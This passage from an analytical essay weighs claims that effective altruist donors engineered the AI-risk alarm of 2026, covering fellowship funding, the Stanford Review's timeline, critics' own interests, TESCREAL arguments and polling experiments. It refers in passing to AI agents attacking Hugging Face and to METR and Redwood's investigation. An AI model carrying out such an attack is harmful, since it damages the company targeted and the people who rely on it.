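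Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme doesn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or choose which offices fellows join. A federal law of 1970 allows non-profits to pay such salaries, and other organisations do the same. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. But Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it added that it valued ideological diversity. The movement's opportunities board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks.

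Politico documented the money, the jobs and some of the fellows' access. It didn't show that a fellow had changed a bill or that the funder had told a fellow what to write. Offices that already worry about AI are also more likely to want an AI fellow, so a senator's interest may be the reason for the fellow's presence rather than the result of it. Comparing draft bills from similar offices with and without fellows would provide better evidence.

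The companies didn't agree on licensing either. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". That makes it hard to describe licensing as Anthropic's plan, though Anthropic might still have benefited from it.

The best-supported complaint is about disclosure. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted people to know where the fellows came from, which would be reasonable even if every fellow gave balanced advice.

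### Was the alarm of 2026 a campaign?

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He calls the organisations linked to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), his claim about public distrust relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn.

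The attacks became much more frequent in September 2026, after Dario Amodei and other AI executives called for slower development. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Trump told the head of the chip company Nvidia that the danger of an AI takeover was a hoax. A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo report that the adviser accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families". Palantir's chief technology officer compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

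Much of this was abuse, but The Stanford Review, a student publication, set out a detailed case in October. It argued that effective altruists had planned to use the Hugging Face attack to win support for a slowdown, and gave this sequence of events:

- On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills. Anthropic ranked first or second among the contributors to each man's campaign.
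- On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with organisational help from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.
- On 26 August, METR and Redwood published their investigation.
- About two weeks later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning that people have since viewed 175 million times.
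- On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of three rival companies endorsed it within hours.

The Stanford Review found ties to effective altruism at nearly every step. For instance, the heads of METR and Redwood have had EA Forum accounts since 2014, and one of Guidelight's leaders spoke at EA Global in 2016 and later worked at Longview.

### Money, belief and planning

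The Stanford Review's case conflates claims that need different evidence. Suppose a heart charity funds two laboratories, and both tell people to eat less salt. The charity may have chosen them because they already held that view, or each laboratory may have reached it from the same data. The laboratories may also have agreed to publish in the same week. It would be a different matter if the charity had written their conclusions.

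| Explanation | What would support it | What critics of the 2026 warnings have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Shared funding | Grants from the same donors | Many examples, mostly from public records |
| Shared belief | The same opinions years before the event | Forum accounts and careers going back about a decade |
| An openly organised appeal | Named organisers and joint statements | The open letter and the two non-profits that helped with it |
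| Direction by a common planner | Instructions, grants conditional on what people say, or several groups knowing the plan in advance | No messages, contracts or witnesses |

The old Forum accounts support the second explanation more than the fourth, because people who have worried about AI since 2014 needed no prompting to be alarmed when AI agents attacked a company. The field also had perhaps 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, so almost any group of AI safety organisations would have a donor or a former employee in common, whether or not they had coordinated.

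The best evidence of planning concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Three accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, including a lawyer at Encode AI and Daniel Kokotajlo. Coxon and the newspaper had clearly prepared the interview beforehand, which is usual for a public resignation. The lawyer and Kokotajlo may also have known about it in advance, or they may have read it when it came out. Even if they did know in advance, that would show that a few people had planned a publicity launch, not that anyone had directed METR, two members of Congress and the heads of four companies.

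Lieu's bill also has a simpler explanation, which is that the attack was the kind of evidence he had asked for two years earlier. In 2024 he was sceptical of claims that Congress needed to crack down on advanced AI, and said he would have to know what the threat was before legislating. He cited the attack when he introduced his bill, though the donations may have helped Anthropic get his attention.

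Stronger evidence could still appear, such as emails showing that a funder had arranged the order of events, or a former employee's account of grants that depended on supporting a slowdown. Congress or a court could demand relevant documents. For now, the published record points to a network of like-minded people who help each other and do some organising openly.

The Bull Moose Project claims in a report that donors around Coefficient Giving have already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls a New York Post article about the report deceptive. Coefficient Giving committed about $519 million to AI safety across 2024 and 2025, so much of the $5.9 billion probably went to other causes, such as malaria. The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's estimate of what Anthropic's co-founders have pledged, but they haven't promised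 that money to AI safety.

### Disagreements, replies and the public

Effective altruists make different demands, whereas a central planner would presumably want them all to make the same one. Elmore's group wants AI development to stop, and she accuses the movement's largest funder of protecting a company. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing the companies down. Others disagree over whether anyone should work at the companies, as the dispute over OpenAI's place on the 80,000 Hours job board showed. Allies can disagree and still coordinate, but these disagreements are public and concern the main aim of the supposed campaign.

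In November, Khaleej Times published replies from the movement. Robinson said its ideas were "just strange enough" that people sometimes genuinely misinterpret them, and that he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold as a result. Neither reply addresses the financial ties, and Robinson was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Nadav Brandes, the genetics researcher, said that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI risk very seriously today. Sacks might agree that the movement had this influence, but not that it was good.

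Most people who worry about AI have no connection with effective altruism, which has only tens of thousands of supporters. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In an NBC poll cited by the Revolving Door Project, just 26% had a positive view of AI.

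Sacks could answer that the campaign frightened the public. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't led to lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, any donors who wanted to manufacture distrust of AI chose a poor message. The polls alone can't settle whether the campaign frightened people, because they don't show where people got their opinions.

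Critics of the community have interests too. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which has invested in the AI coding company Replit and the defence company Anduril, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that a donor with a stake in Nvidia sits on the board of the Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to regulate AI lightly. Gold's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) reports that the administration has run a meme campaign that casts effective altruists as the enemy. None of this makes Sacks wrong about who funds AI safety, and much of what he says about that funding is public record.

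### Does talk of extinction help the companies?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make nearly the opposite accusation to Sacks's. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), they group effective altruism with longtermism, rationalism, transhumanism and three related sets of ideas. They argue that these ideas descend from the eugenics movement and drive the attempt to build AGI. In their view, developers harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while using words such as "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

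The argument about accountability doesn't depend on the history. A company that warns its next product might end the world also suggests that the product will be immensely powerful and that only careful people, such as its own staff, should build it. Politicians may then spend their time on future models instead of on biased systems already on sale. This can happen without anyone lying, and a person who sincerely believes in the danger may be more useful to the company than a cynic.

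In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything, since it groups loosely connected beliefs. It also hides a disagreement that matters here, because it covers both Elmore and Anthropic's staff, whose work she wants to stop.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from current harms, partly by creating hype and attracting investment. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It also points out that companies express strong concern about immediate harms that could hurt their brands. But it accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if the talk is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms.

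The best experimental evidence is about individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK saw different portrayals of AI's risks. The apocalyptic warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms.

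This is strong evidence against the idea that more fear of extinction leaves people with less concern about bias or job losses. But a Senate committee's time for hearings is more limited than a person's capacity for worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped to write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that people in his field fear they will get "one shot" before Congress loses interest in AI, and a survey experiment can't test whether they are right.

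Experts' concerns don't divide neatly into present and future either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, the centralisation of power by 23.5% and disinformation by 22.1%. Random choices among the 24 risks would have given each one 12.5%, so even the leading concerns were far from a consensus.

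Some predicted AI risks have also become real since 2023, when Venkatasubramanian called the movement's worries "speculative science fiction". METR has removed finding new software security flaws from its list of things AI might one day do, because AI can now do it. Human extinction is still a forecast, but the bills of July 2026 responded to an attack that had already happened. To find out whether the extinction forecast has drawn attention away from other problems, researchers would need to count hearings, laws and research grants over several years, and find a way to estimate what politicians would otherwise have done with the time.
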